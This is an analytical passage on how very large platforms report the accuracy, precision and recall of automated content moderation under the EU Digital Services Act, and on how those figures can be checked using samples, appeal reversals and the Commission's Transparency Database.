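Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA requires platforms to report how they use automated tools in moderation, including indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. Micro and small companies are exempt. Article 42(2)(c) also requires very large platforms to break these indicators down by each official language of the member states.

The Act does not specify which indicators to use, so at first platforms chose their own. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) found in *From Reports to Reality* that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4 percent, while TikTok reported an error rate of 1.4 percent. These figures did not show which service made more mistakes.

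*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, and to describe how they calculated them. Where possible, platforms should also describe how errors vary between groups, such as demographic categories. Very large platforms report every six months, within two months of the period's end. They may correct a report but must mark the changes and keep every version online for five years, so anyone who cites a figure should note the version. The first reports in this format cover July to December 2025, and most very large platforms published a second round in August 2026.

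The instructions for these fields do not specify a sample size, how to draw the sample, or who should judge it. They also call for all three measures "for automatically removed content", which makes sense only for precision. A platform cannot calculate recall without also looking for violations among the posts that stayed up.

### The first figures in the common format

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports from eight large social media platforms with 630 million statements of reasons. The first three columns of figures below come from the platforms, and the last is calculated from those figures.

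| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of the sample that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | About 1% at most |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| YouTube (adverts) | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | About 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63–86% |
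| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |

Facebook's software can miss nearly half of all violations and still be reported as 100 percent accurate if few posts break the rules. If 5,000 posts in a million break a rule, software with a recall of 0.52 and a precision of 0.96 removes 2,600 posts correctly and about 108 wrongly, and misses 2,400. That is about 2,500 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.75 percent, which rounds to 100 percent.

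The same reasoning works in reverse, and gives the last column. Let s be the share of posts in the sample that break a rule. The software misses s × (1 − recall) and correctly removes s × recall. For every correct removal it makes (1 − precision) / precision wrongful ones. Together these two kinds of mistake must equal 1 − accuracy, so

s = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision].

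This assumes that the platform calculated all three figures from the same sample. If it averaged them over several tools or countries, the formula gives only a rough estimate. Snapchat must have done something like this. It reported a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.84, but with that precision and recall, the accuracy for any single sample would be at least about 0.89, even allowing for rounding.

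The implied shares of rule-breaking content suggest that the platforms measured very different things. About 1 percent is plausible for a sample of everything users post. TikTok's 96 percent is implausibly high for such a sample, so TikTok probably measured its tools mainly on content it had already flagged or removed.

Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports the company's statement that automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6 percent of those decisions later proved accurate. These match the recall and precision figures that TikTok publishes. TikTok can count only the violations it knows about, so its "recall" is presumably the share of known violations that software dealt with, and violations that nobody noticed would not lower it.

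Facebook's recall of 0.52 therefore doesn't show that its software misses more than TikTok's, because Facebook may have attempted a harder measurement. Ranking the platforms by recall could reward those that searched least thoroughly for the harmful content they missed.

YouTube's recall of 0.0015 is so low that it probably doesn't measure the share of violations its software catches. If it did, the software would correctly remove about 16 of every million items, wrongly remove about three and miss nearly 11,000 violations. Its accuracy, to four decimal places, would be the same if it removed nothing. YouTube also reported about 30 million actions on user content that it took on its own initiative. If software had taken all of them, at about 19 per million items, it would have had to check about 1.6 trillion items in six months. This is a guess, but YouTube may have divided one tool's removals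 by its estimate of all violations.

Before relying on any of these figures, it is worth checking:

- which decisions the figure covers
- what the platform counts as an error
- who labelled the sample
- whether the breakdown is by language or by country
- how the platform rounded the figure

A platform may publish its written explanations in a different file from its figures. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), the Danish-language page for Snapchat's report, offers eleven separate files. The eighth covers automated tools, and the eleventh contains the written explanations.

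### Which decisions the figure covers

Facebook reported taking 171.8 million actions on its own initiative under its terms in the second half of 2025. If its precision of 0.96 applied to all of them, about 6.9 million would have been wrong.

The published error rate probably doesn't cover most of Facebook's actions, because the template asks for the precision of automatic removals of content, and most of those actions are against accounts. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, lists 108.7 million closed accounts and 23.8 million removed posts. Software closed 97 percent of the accounts, mostly under the heading "account integrity". In the second half of the year, according to Trujillo and colleagues, accounts made up about three quarters of Facebook's statements of reasons.

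| What the 4 percent is applied to | Number of actions | Implied mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All own-initiative actions, July–December 2025 | 171.8 million | 6.9 million |
| The quarter that probably did not concern accounts | About 43 million | 1.7 million |
| Posts removed by software, January–June 2025 | 19.3 million | 0.8 million |

The last row uses the precision figure from the following half-year, so it gives only an order of magnitude. Leaving out accounts would also miss a lot of harm. Meta restored 861,537 Facebook accounts after complaints in the first half of 2025, although it may have had reasonable suspicions about some of them and restored them once the users proved who they were.

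Including accounts can also make the average misleadingly low, because it adds a huge number of closures that nobody reverses. For the first half of 2025, Meta published an overall overturn rate of 4.1 percent for everything that software acted on across Facebook and Instagram. The rate for Facebook posts was higher in all 24 official EU languages, ranging from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese. The overall figure must therefore include something else with a lower rate, most likely the millions of closed accounts. The German rate of 18.5 percent is more informative than the overall rate for someone whose German post was removed.

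What a platform counts can also change over time. Sekwenz and colleagues found that Instagram's reported content removals fell from 76.3 million to 6.8 million over its first four DSA reports, without an explanation. In the first report, 71.4 million of the removals were in no named category. An error rate from that report and one from two years later may cover almost entirely different kinds of removals, even if Instagram calculated both the same way.

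### What counts as an error

The overturn rate that Meta published until 2025 is the share of its automatic actions that it later reversed. This rate is easy to calculate because it needs no sample or extra reviewers. But it includes a mistake only if Meta corrected it, and most people never appeal. Meta conceded in the Facebook report that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

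The cutoff for counting reversals also lowers the overturn rate. For decisions made between January and June 2025, Meta counted reversals only until the end of July. EU users have at least six months to complain, so if Meta removed a post on 30 June and restored it after an appeal in September, the rate would not include that reversal. Meta said that only a small portion of reversals may come too late to count, which is plausible because people who appeal tend to do so quickly.

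Precision should be a better measure, because a platform can estimate it by having people check a random sample of removals, including uncontested ones. Meta could do this through the regular audits described in the Meta report, which cover random samples of decisions by software and by reviewers. Before a new tool goes live, Meta also runs it without letting it act and has people check what it would have removed. The report gives no results from the audits or the tests.

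It is unclear how much changed when Meta switched to reporting precision. Subtracting the earlier overturn rate of 4.1 percent from 100 percent gives 95.9 percent, almost exactly the precision of 0.96 that Facebook reported for the next half-year. This may be a coincidence, particularly as the earlier figure also covered Instagram. But if Meta calculated precision this way, the new figure has all the weaknesses of the old one.

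Meta's worldwide figures are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put precision at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram, and acknowledged that about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta's EU figures, which cover a period that includes those three months, were 96 percent for Facebook and 97 percent for Instagram. Instagram is therefore slightly ahead of Facebook in the EU figures but behind it in the global ones.

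The two sets of figures could both be right. One covers the EU, while the other covers the world and includes removals by human reviewers. But reviewers alone are unlikely to explain the gap. In early 2025, software made about 81 percent of Facebook's post removals in the EU. If it got 4 percent of them wrong, reviewers would have had to get about 36 percent of theirs wrong to bring the overall error rate to 10 percent. Differences between regions or in the definition of an error seem more likely explanations. Until Meta explains the gap, 4 to 10 percent is a reasonable range for estimating wrongful removals on Facebook, though neither end is settled.

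### Who labelled the sample

To measure precision, someone has to decide which removals were correct. If that person has the same instructions and limited context as the original moderator, they will tend to repeat the original mistake, as the second reviewer of the Argentine poem did. If that post had been included in a quality sample and the checker had seen only one image, Meta would have counted the removal as correct. High precision may therefore mean only that two people at the same company agreed.

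The same problem can arise if one language model both moderates posts and labels the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company was using AI to help measure how common violating content is, and that its next reports would reflect this. A platform needs such an estimate to calculate recall, the share of violating content it removed. If the measuring model misses the same coded insults as the moderating model, recall will look better than it is. The announcement was about the amount of violating content, not precision, so it doesn't show that AI now decides which removals count as wrongful.

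### Languages, countries and rounding

Of the eight platforms, only Facebook and Instagram published figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest didn't break its figures down by language or by country. Trujillo and colleagues are inconsistent about LinkedIn, saying in one place that it covered 22 languages and in another that it reported by country.

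Snapchat said that it generally does not track the language of posts, or cannot because of the type of content, so it reported figures by country instead. Country is a poor substitute for language in places such as Belgium, which has three official languages. Country figures can also hide errors in a minority language, because a figure for Latvia would mix posts in Latvian and Russian. But a breakdown by official language leaves out Russian, Arabic and Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak.

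The template also excludes some mistakes that arise from language. Platforms count a post in several languages under the language of the offending part, and leave a post out of the language figures if only its images break a rule. The removal of the breast cancer post, for example, probably would not count towards the Portuguese error rate, even though software that could read its Portuguese heading might have left it up.

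Rounding sounds like a minor point, but the numbers are so large that it matters. Facebook's 0.96 could be anything from 0.955 to 0.965. On 171.8 million actions, that is an uncertainty of about 860,000 mistakes in either direction. X reported a precision of 0.998 and about 20.9 million own-initiative actions, which would imply only about 42,000 mistakes in total. (That number should also be treated with caution, given what X's other figures suggest about its sample.)

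### The Transparency Database

Readers can check some of the counts behind these figures in the Commission's Transparency Database. Since September 2023, online platforms have had to send it their statements of reasons, which anyone can search or download. Each entry covers one decision. It states the restriction, the category of violation, the type of content, and whether the platform relied on the law or its terms. It also gives the dates of the post and the decision, what prompted the platform to act, and whether software was involved.

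The database contains neither the posts nor anything that identifies the users, so an outsider cannot judge whether any of the decisions was right. Omitting this information protects people's privacy, and republishing billions of removed posts would be absurd.

The European Commission changed the categories in the database to match those in the reports, so that people could check one against the other. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents this as a way to find mismatches, and there were many. The next table compares the own-initiative actions under platforms' terms that Trujillo and colleagues counted in each source for the second half of 2025.

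| Service | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube (adverts) | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
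| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The database count and the report count are reasonably close for Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's adverts. For user content on YouTube, the report count is about 176 times the database count. Applying YouTube's precision of 0.864 gives about 23,000 mistakes on the database count and about 4.1 million on the report count. Even an accurate error rate is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which count to apply it to.

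Trujillo and colleagues caution that a mismatch shows that the two sources disagree, but not which is more accurate or why. Platforms might count decisions differently, assign them to different periods or interpret categories in their own way. The comparison also cannot reveal decisions that a platform leaves out of both sources. Still, assigning decisions made around New Year to different periods is unlikely to explain a 176-fold difference.

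Some labels are doubtful too. Snapchat attributed about 1.76 million decisions in the database to notices of illegal content, but only 2,961 in its report. It may have labelled many decisions it made on its own initiative as responses to notices. If so, the results of any study that used the database to test whether notices lead to over-removal would be badly distorted.

Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of automation, yet labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its entries as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X recorded the decisions on the same day that users created the posts. These labels therefore do not prove that a person was involved, which matters to users who want to challenge a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

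Sekwenz and colleagues found similar problems when they compared Instagram's earlier reports on closed accounts with the database. Instagram counted about 18.0 million in its third report, against 12.6 million in the database. For the fourth report, the database had more, at 23.7 million against 18.5 million. A type of closure that Instagram never submitted to the database might explain the first gap, but not the second.

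The common format lets researchers run most of these checks by program, whereas they previously had to match different categories by hand. Trujillo and colleagues recommend requiring platforms' reports to pass an automatic check before publication. This would catch missing languages and wrong codes. A slightly more thorough check could also have rejected Snapchat's impossible combination of figures, but neither could detect a badly drawn sample.

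### What the database can show about wrongful removals

Suppose a user in Germany had posted the Al-Shifa video to condemn the attack, and Meta's software had removed it. The database would record that a video was removed on a certain day under a category such as violence, but not that the user had condemned the attack. The entry for a video that celebrated the killing could look exactly the same, so analysing the database could not separate the wrongful removal from the correct one.

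Repeated mistakes are just as hard to find. When Meta's software removed copies of the Colombian police cartoon, the sign of a mistake was that hundreds of users had lost the same image. The database would list each removal separately, with nothing to connect it to the others, so an outsider could not discover that they all came from one image wrongly added to Meta's bank of banned images.

The database is more useful for spotting changes. If a platform lowered its removal thresholds during a war, as Meta did in October 2023, automated removals for violence or hate speech should rise. But they would also rise if people posted more violent material, and the database does not record how many posts stayed up.

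In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements of reasons from the eight months around the June 2024 European Parliament elections. They found no meaningful sign that platforms had adapted their moderation, but they could not tell whether platforms had really changed nothing or the structure of the database had hidden the changes. The data therefore left a fairly basic question unresolved for a period when wrongful removals of political speech would have been especially harmful.

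Reporting delays add to the difficulty. For each day in the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues calculated the average delay between a platform's decisions and the statements it submitted about them. The median of those daily averages was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. X submitted nothing on 52 days. Someone who downloads the data a week after an election could mistake late reporting for a low number of moderation decisions.

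Entries in the database record a platform's original decision but have no field for whether the platform later reversed it. Adding one would make the database much more informative about mistakes, and it should not be very difficult, because platforms already count their reversals for the transparency reports. Researchers could then see which rules, types of content and automated tools produced the most reversals. They would still miss wrongful removals that nobody appealed, but they could find clusters of acknowledged mistakes without waiting for the platform to point them out.

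## Checking a published error rate against samples and appeal records

The two main ways to check a platform's published error rate are to have people judge a random sample of its decisions again, and to compare the rate with the number of mistakes the platform has admitted on appeal. A good sample gives an estimate of the true rate, while appeal records give only a minimum. But appeal records take very little effort to use, and a platform cannot easily dispute its own admissions.

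### Estimating precision from removed posts

Estimating precision requires a sample of removals only. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, describe the statistics as simple. The platform picks removals at random, including ones nobody appealed, and people decide whether each post broke the rule. If precision is about 95 percent, roughly 1,800 removals are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. The required sample size barely depends on the total number of removals, so a sample of that size would do for Facebook or a much smaller service.

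Facebook's published figures leave it unclear whether about 4 percent or about 10 percent of its removals are wrong. Reviewing 400 randomly chosen removals would be enough to tell which.

A large platform probably needs an exact estimate of precision even when precision is close to 100 percent, although Wei and colleagues think the estimate is unnecessary then because the system is working well. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), software removed 12.3 million Instagram posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. At that volume, the difference between 99 and 99.5 percent precision would be about 62,000 wrongful removals.

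Judging the posts is the harder part because many will be borderline, and deciding whether a post was illegal may require a lawyer or even a court. The people who label the sample should not know what the software decided or whether an appeal succeeded, and they need to see the whole post. Wei and colleagues insist on human labels because a classifier would add its own mistakes to the estimate.

Who the labellers are also matters. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta and so presumably have first-hand knowledge, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that a platform's auditors usually share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are measuring.

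### Why recall costs more to estimate

Estimating recall requires finding violations among the posts that stayed up, where they are usually rare. If one remaining post in 1,000 breaks the rule, a random sample of 1,000 will contain one violation on average, but could easily contain none or three.

Wei and colleagues calculated how many posts people would have to label to estimate the share of missed violations with 95 percent confidence. In the table, "within 20 percent" means that if the true share is 0.1 percent, the estimate should fall between 0.08 and 0.12 percent.

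| Share of remaining posts that break the rule | Labels needed to get within 20 percent | Labels needed to get within 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 |

For a share p, the number of labels in the middle column is about 96 × (1 − p) / p. Measuring violations that are ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as many labels.

The burden of producing 96,000 labels depends on the platform. The annotator in the study labelled about 600 short comments an hour, so the work would take 160 hours, and Meta could obviously afford that labour. But those labels would produce only one figure for one rule, and other material takes longer to judge. At a minute per video, a sample of the same size would take 1,600 hours. Wei and colleagues argue that an excessive burden could infringe a company's freedom to conduct a business under the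 EU Charter. This argument seems stronger for small platforms than for the largest ones.

One proposal is to reduce the labeling work through stratified sampling. A classifier first sorts the remaining posts into, say, eight groups, from least to most suspicious. People label some posts from every group, and the platform weights each group's result by the group's size. Groups in which almost nothing breaks the rule need few labels, so people can label more posts from the uncertain groups. A poor classifier makes this less efficient but does not bias the result, because people still judge the posts.

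Wei and colleagues tested the method on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, with a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. The filter was nearly 95 percent accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments. Estimating the number of missed toxic comments to within 20 percent took 2,247 labels with random sampling and about 940 with stratified sampling.

They then estimated what share of personal attacks moderators had removed in six Reddit forums in December 2022. Recall was at most 10 percent in the politics forum and at most 84 percent in the legal advice forum. These are upper limits because Wei and colleagues had no complete record of the removed comments and assumed that every one was a personal attack. Moderators of the legal forum remove many comments for being off topic, which probably explains much of its high score. Similarly, a platform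 that assumes its removals were correct can raise the recall in its own report by removing more innocent posts.

Labelling mistakes also matter more when violations are rare. If one in 1,000 of the posts left up breaks the rule, and labellers wrongly mark one compliant post in 1,000 as a violation, the estimated number of missed violations roughly doubles. Wei and the study's annotator disagreed about four of the 100 comments they both labelled. A platform that wants a credible recall figure will therefore probably need a second labeller to check every post that the first marks as a violation.

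### What successful appeals can prove

Platforms already record appeals, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* gives an example from late 2024, when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was removing more innocent posts, but it doesn't show how many, because some people and groups are much more likely to appeal than others. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook advised it to publish its reversal rates, but not as its only public measure of accuracy.

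Agarwal and colleagues use appeals to find a minimum number of errors and do not try to estimate the total. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they have not tried the method on any platform's data.

Suppose a platform made D removals in some period and later reversed R of them on appeal. If every reversal admits a mistake, and no two reversals concern the same removal, there were at least R wrongful removals. Some reversals do not admit a mistake, for instance when a platform restores a post as a goodwill gesture. If e is the share of reversals of that kind, then

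wrongful removals ≥ (1 − e) × R.

Now suppose the platform committed itself in advance to an error budget b, the highest share of wrong removals it would accept. A precision target of 97 percent means an error budget of 3 percent. The platform has missed its target if

(1 − e) × R / D > b.

In Agarwal and colleagues' example, a platform makes one million removals, reverses 47,000 of them and has an error budget of 3 percent, or 30,000 mistakes. If all the reversals were warranted, at least 4.7 percent of the removals were wrong. The platform could have met its target only if at least 17,000 of the reversals, or 36.2 percent, were unwarranted. This result is useful even when the exact share of unwarranted reversals is unknown, because to claim it met the target, the platform would have to argue that it should have rejected more than a third of the appeals it granted.

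Appeals that the platform grants set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. The usual objection to appeal data, that the people who appeal are unrepresentative, is a good reason not to use appeals as an estimate, but it doesn't affect this minimum. If the platform admits that it wrongly removed 47,000 people's posts, the true number of mistakes can't be lower, however many people didn't appeal. When fewer people appeal, the minimum falls further below the true number.

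For the same reason, the check does not have to wait until all the appeals have arrived. The platform in the example exceeds its budget once it has granted 30,000 appeals, 64 percent of the eventual total. A worse platform, on course to grant 150,000 appeals, would reach 30,000 after 20 percent. Because the count involves no sampling, checking it every day does not increase the risk of a false alarm the way repeating a statistical test would.

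### When the minimum is wrong

The calculation works only if the reversals counted are reversals of the removals counted. For example, if someone divides a platform's reversals from January to June by its removals in the same months, some of those reversals will concern posts removed in December. If the platform removed far fewer posts after New Year, the result will be too high. A restoration log may also mix successful appeals with bulk restorations or with appeals about other kinds of decision. Agarwal and colleagues think such a mismatch is the most likely explanation when a platform appears to have exceeded its budget, so it is the first thing to rule out. They add that a platform that cannot match its reversals to its removals cannot tell which decisions its published precision covers, which is also a defect worth reporting.

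A reversal on appeal does not show that the removal was wrong if the platform relaxed the rule in the meantime, or if its appeal reviewers restore posts whenever they are in doubt. Platforms can measure how common such reversals are by having reviewers who don't know the appeal's outcome re-judge a sample of granted appeals under the original standard.

New evidence is harder to handle, because it can justify restoring a listing that the platform was right to remove. Agarwal and colleagues therefore count a reversal only if the second reviewer had the same evidence and context as the first. But this condition excludes some obvious mistakes. Meta's moderators saw one image of the Argentine poem, while the experts who restored it saw all eight, so the reversal would not count even though the post never broke the rule.

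The minimum therefore leaves out many mistakes made because a reviewer lacked context. Meta's new appeal form will let users add explanations, which should lead to more reversals of this kind. A platform could also abuse the condition by treating every explanation as new evidence. An appeal that only points out something already visible in the post, such as the Portuguese heading in the breast cancer case, should still count.

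### Why a clean result proves nothing

The three invented platforms that illustrated reversal rates earlier show how much the method can miss. Each made one million removals.

| Platform | Warranted reversals | Minimum error rate | True error rate | Does the check reveal a missed 3% budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor first decisions | 40,000 | 4% | 40% | Yes |
| Selective appeals | 20,000 | 2% | 5% | No |
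| Generous review | 5,000 | 0.5% | 5% | No |

All three exceeded a 3 percent limit, but the check detects only the first, and even then the minimum error rate it gives is a tenth of the true rate.

The check sometimes cannot detect excess errors. If users can appeal only 2 percent of a platform's removals, reversals can never exceed a 3 percent error budget, however many removals were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such results as "uninformative", using a threshold they publish before looking at the data. They also warn that a platform can keep reversals low by granting fewer appeals, so a fall in reversals does not by itself show that fewer removals are wrong.

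Sampling does not necessarily solve this problem. If the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misunderstand the same reclaimed slur, users will lose their appeals and the sample will not reveal the mistake. This is probably the best reason to have outsiders label at least part of the sample.

### Comparing the two methods with each other

Suppose a sample suggests that 2 to 4 percent of a million removals were wrong, or at most 40,000, but the platform has already reversed 47,000 on appeal. Agarwal and colleagues considered using such a contradiction as a warning sign of poor moderation and concluded that it does not work. The upper limit from a sound sample will almost always be higher than the true number of mistakes, and therefore higher than the number of valid reversals. A platform whose error rate rose from 3 to 20 percent would still pass this check if its sample reflected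 the increase.

But the comparison is useful for deciding whether to believe a published figure. A contradiction suggests that the sample was bad or that the two sets of records cover different decisions. The comparison is a more direct test than checking a platform's reports against one another, as Sekwenz and colleagues did for Instagram, because it uses decisions that the platform has reversed. A contradiction can also arise by chance. If each comparison carried a 2.5 percent risk of a false alarm, 100 independent comparisons would produce at least one 92 percent of the time, although the actual risk is usually much lower.

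### A ceiling on recall

User reports can limit a platform's recall in the same way. Let C be the number of posts that the platform left up and then removed after someone reported them, and let d be the share of those that were not really mistakes. If the platform made T correct removals, then

recall ≤ T / (T + (1 − d) × C).

T cannot exceed the total number of removals. With one million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses, recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7 percent, assuming all the misses were real. Subtracting the 47,000 reversed removals lowers this maximum to 87.2 percent. A platform with these figures could not have reached a recall target of 95 percent. Any platform whose confirmed misses exceed about 5.3 percent of its removals has missed that target, under the same assumption.

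This takes much less work than labelling 96,000 posts, but it gives only an upper limit on recall. It also requires the platform to count removals of the content in question by every method it uses. If it leaves out posts that another tool removed, the limit will be too low and may wrongly suggest that the platform missed its target.

The figures that Trujillo and colleagues compiled include a recall of 94 percent for TikTok. If that figure covers only known violations, it is close to an upper limit on true recall, not an estimate of it.

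### Estimating the mistakes nobody appeals

The number of valid reversals is only a minimum for wrongful removals, and it may be too low to be of much use. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Schwemer proposed in 2024 using an estimate of the share of wrongful decisions that nobody appeals. If half of wronged users appeal, 47,000 valid reversals imply 94,000 wrongful removals, but if only a quarter do, the total is 188,000.

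That number would be more informative, but it depends almost entirely on a share that nobody outside the platform knows and that probably differs between groups of users. Anyone with a random sample of removals could work out the share, but they could also calculate the error rate directly from that sample. The approach might still be useful for following trends between samples if people's willingness to appeal stays fairly stable.

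Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals they catch twice. A platform could similarly estimate its total mistakes from how many appear both in its sample and among its successful appeals. Agarwal and colleagues reject this method because it assumes that the two ways of finding mistakes are independent. Users are more likely to appeal an obvious mistake, and auditors are more likely to notice it, so the overlap would be too large and the estimated total too low.

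### Why platforms have no target to miss

The error budget test needs a target that the platform set in advance, but neither the DSA nor the European Commission's reporting template requires one. Recital 26 of the DSA comes closest to a standard, calling for the technology that platforms use in voluntary searches for illegal content to be reliable enough to limit errors "to the maximum extent possible", but it sets no numerical target.

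Platforms probably have such targets internally. X, for example, says it launches an automated tool once reviewers have confirmed that it meets "an acceptable standard of accuracy", but that description gives no figure.

Some existing data come close to what the test needs. For example, Meta's overturn rate of 18.5 percent for Facebook posts in German measures reversals of a fixed set of decisions. Meta did not promise 95 percent precision for those posts, but if it had, it could have kept that promise only if at least about 73 percent of the reversals were not admissions of a mistake.

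The law also does not specify how to decide which removals were correct. Agarwal and colleagues believe a platform may lawfully calculate its accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal. A platform with one million removals and 47,000 reversals would then report 95.3 percent accuracy. Checking that figure against the appeal records would be circular, because it comes from those records. The platform could also raise the figure by rejecting more appeals.

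Estimating the error rate from appeals takes the least work, since the platform already has the numbers. It is debatable whether this method satisfies the reporting template, because a removal can be wrong even if nobody appeals it. Platforms must disclose their method, so readers should at least be able to find out whether a figure came from a sample or from appeals.

### The proposed error budget

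Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish targets for precision and recall before the period begins, and set them without using appeal outcomes. Each target would apply to a defined group of decisions, such as automatic removals of hate speech in Polish. The platform would later publish:

- how many posts it removed, and how many of those removals users could appeal
- how many of those same removals it reversed, and how many missed harms it confirmed
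- the precision and recall it achieved, and whether they came from a sample, from appeals or from neither
- when it set the target, and whether the target covers this particular period or is only a long-term aim

The last item matters because a platform that misses its target could otherwise reply that the target was aspirational.

Platforms already hold most of this information. The European Commission counted nearly 50 million reversals over two years, which suggests there are enough appeals to make the test worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues say the current template already provides, or nearly provides, most of the counts. This is somewhat optimistic, because users have at least six months to appeal, so a reversal often applies to a removal counted in an earlier report, and the template's instructions do not ask platforms to link the two.

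The most obvious objection is that platforms would set easy targets, such as 80 percent precision, which they would rarely miss. Agarwal and colleagues would require companies to publish the target they use internally and explain any change to it. Outsiders could not verify that the published target is the one used internally without access to company documents. Even so, a platform that published an 80 percent target would face pressure to justify accepting one wrong removal in five, while platforms currently don't have to declare any target.

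A platform might also keep the same target but change which posts it covers, for example by moving difficult posts into another category. Agarwal and colleagues would therefore fix both the target and the definition of the group of posts it covers. They would not prescribe a measurement method, because a bad compulsory method would be worse than several methods that platforms disclose.

The number of targets could become unmanageable. Meta reports Instagram removals under 14 named rules, and the EU has 24 official languages, which already makes 336 combinations of rule and language. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring targets only for combinations with enough decisions for the check to work, and publishing the share of combinations that have a target. They concede that sampling would then leave small markets unexamined.

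This concession may be unnecessary for precision. Software removed about 14,500 Instagram posts in the EU under the rule on violent and graphic content in the first half of 2025, or about 600 per official language on average. Meta could have people check all of these removals instead of a sample, which would take about 240 hours at a minute each. Recall is harder to measure because the number of posts left up is large even in a small language.

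A more serious problem is that an error budget would give platforms a new reason to reject valid appeals, because every reversal would count against the budget. The dispute bodies could expose some of these wrongful rejections, but they hear few cases, and only from users who choose to bring them. A platform with an error budget should therefore also have to publish the results of an independent check on a random sample of the appeals it rejected.

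## Finding errors that fall on particular languages, groups or subjects

A platform can meet a demanding precision target and still get a large share of its removals wrong in one language. Suppose 97 percent of removals are correct in its larger languages, but only 60 percent are correct in a smaller language that accounts for 5 percent of all removals. The platform's overall precision would still be about 95 percent.

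| | Removals | Wrongful removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger languages | 950,000 | 28,500 | 97% |
| Smaller language | 50,000 | 20,000 | 60% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 48,500 | 95% |

The platform could truthfully report a precision of 95 percent, although 41 percent of its mistakes would be in the smaller language. Raising precision in that language to the level of the others would add less than two points to the overall figure, so a company that tracks only the overall figure has little reason to do it.

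The same calculation applies to a dialect, a subject, or posts that mention a particular group. A platform that checks a random sample of removals may already have the evidence without knowing it. A sample of 1,800 removals would include about 90 in the smaller language, about 36 of them wrong. Sorting the results by language would reveal this error rate, but only if the checkers had recorded the language of each post.

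### Comparing error rates between groups

Comparing precision across groups can be misleading, because precision falls as violations become rarer, even if the software works equally well in each group. With the rates from the earlier example, precision is about 48 percent in a language where 1 percent of posts break the rule and 83 percent in one where 5 percent do, although an innocent post is equally likely to be removed in both.

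The false positive rate measures that risk directly, so a fair comparison needs both it and precision. A language with many violations could have excellent precision while its innocent users lose more posts than anyone else. Low precision matters even where the false positive rates are equal, because it shows where rechecking removals would restore the most posts.

A platform that knows its precision in a language can estimate its false positive rate by dividing the number of wrongful removals by the number of posts in that language. This works when violations are rare, as they usually are. Outsiders can't make this estimate from the Transparency Database, which does not record how many posts stayed up.

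### Who relabels the posts

Labellers who don't know a dialect can misread posts written in it. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that tweets with features of African American English had received higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those ratings were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. People who knew which dialect a tweet was in were less likely to rate it as offensive, which suggests that the labelling caused part of the problem.

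Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, had Arabic speakers relabel posts that Facebook had removed. In May 2021 they circulated a form through one author's Facebook account, and users sent in 588 responses, 448 of them complete enough to use. Ten Arab annotators judged each post. About 60 percent of the annotators thought the posts broke none of Facebook's rules, and 71 percent personally thought the posts needed no moderation.

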